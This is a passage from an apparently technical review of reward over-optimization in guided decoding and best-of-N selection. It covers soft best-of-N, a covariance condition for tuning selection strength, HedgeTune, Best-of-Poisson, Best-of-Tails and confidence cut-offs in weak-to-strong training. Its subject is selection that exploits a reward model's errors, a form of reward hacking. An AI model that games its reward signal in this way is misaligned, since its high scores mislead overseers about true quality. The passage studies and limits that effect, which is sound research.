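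Quality can decline without over-optimization. When ARGS used stronger guidance, its score eventually fell even though the same reward model was used to steer and grade the text. The search had become bad at finding high-scoring answers, whereas over-optimization finds answers that score higher than they deserve.

### Limiting over-optimization

One remedy is soft best-of-N, which selects less aggressively. It draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In a test where the scores were misleading only for the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

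The best λ satisfies a simple condition. If q is the true quality of an answer and r is the guide's score, the effect of a small increase in λ is

d/dλ E[q] = Cov(q, r)

where the average and the covariance are taken over the answers that the current λ selects. Stronger selection helps as long as better-scoring answers in this group also tend to be better in truth. At the peak, the covariance is zero. The same identity holds for a single step of token reweighting, with V in place of r and the true value of the next prefix in place of q.

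Khalaf and colleagues use such conditions in HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both kinds of score. The sample can be small compared with later use, so a developer could pay for an expensive judge once. The result still depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge shares the guide's errors, the covariance stays positive and HedgeTune recommends guidance that is too strong.

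They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. It comes very close to the exact optimum for reward with a KL penalty and has only one setting to tune. It optimizes the guide's score more efficiently but doesn't make the score more accurate, so it needs a limit too.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule for each prompt based on how the scores are distributed near the maximum. On a score scale from 0 to 1, it models the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). Only one answer in 10,000 scores within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 0.25, but more than half do when κ = 4.

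They argue that bold selection works best in the first case, called a light tail, because good answers are rare and a cautious rule would miss them. In the second case, a heavy tail, bold selection tends to favor answers with extreme scores, which are the least reliable. Their method estimates κ from the candidates' scores and moves between two ways of weighting the candidates. The bold rule weights each candidate by exp(λ × score), and the cautious rule weights each in proportion to its score. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the bold rule, and twice the weight under the cautious rule.

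Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Unlike HedgeTune, their method doesn't need true scores to set κ. The drawback is that the distribution of the guide's scores can't show whether the guide is right. Two reward models could give the same distribution even if one ranked the answers correctly and the other backwards.

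Both papers select among complete answers. Token-level guidance applies its scores many times per answer, so it has more opportunities to exploit an error in them. A study could check for this by raising λ step by step and plotting the guide's score alongside an unrelated judge's. Hu and colleagues come close to this test. They found that stronger guidance at every token could lower the evaluator's score, which is consistent with either over-optimization or simple noise. In value-filtered decoding, measured safety rises or levels off as the filter gets stricter, but the judge also supplied the training labels, so a decline in true safety could go unnoticed.

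### How a cut-off changes the count of errors

A 2026 study examined bias and variance in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. Bias is the error that remains on average over many training runs, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The study used PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF to examine another kind of error, where the strong model is confident but wrong. The number of these errors depended heavily on the confidence threshold the researchers used to count them.

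Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 70 have a confidence above 0.6, 30 above 0.8 and 5 above 0.95. Confident errors look typical with a cut-off of 0.6 and rare with a cut-off of 0.95, so a useful report gives the count over a range of cut-offs.

This problem also arises in decoding, where gates divide predictions into confident and uncertain ones. A claim that an uncertainty gate misses few harmful tokens means little without the threshold, because a different threshold could sharply change how many it misses. The errors arise differently in decoding, since a frozen strong model can't learn the guide's mistakes, although it may continue from text that contains them.

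Averaging several separately trained guides would reduce variance, the errors that differ between guides. It wouldn't remove bias they all learned from the same reward model, and a judge from the same source might not detect that bias either.
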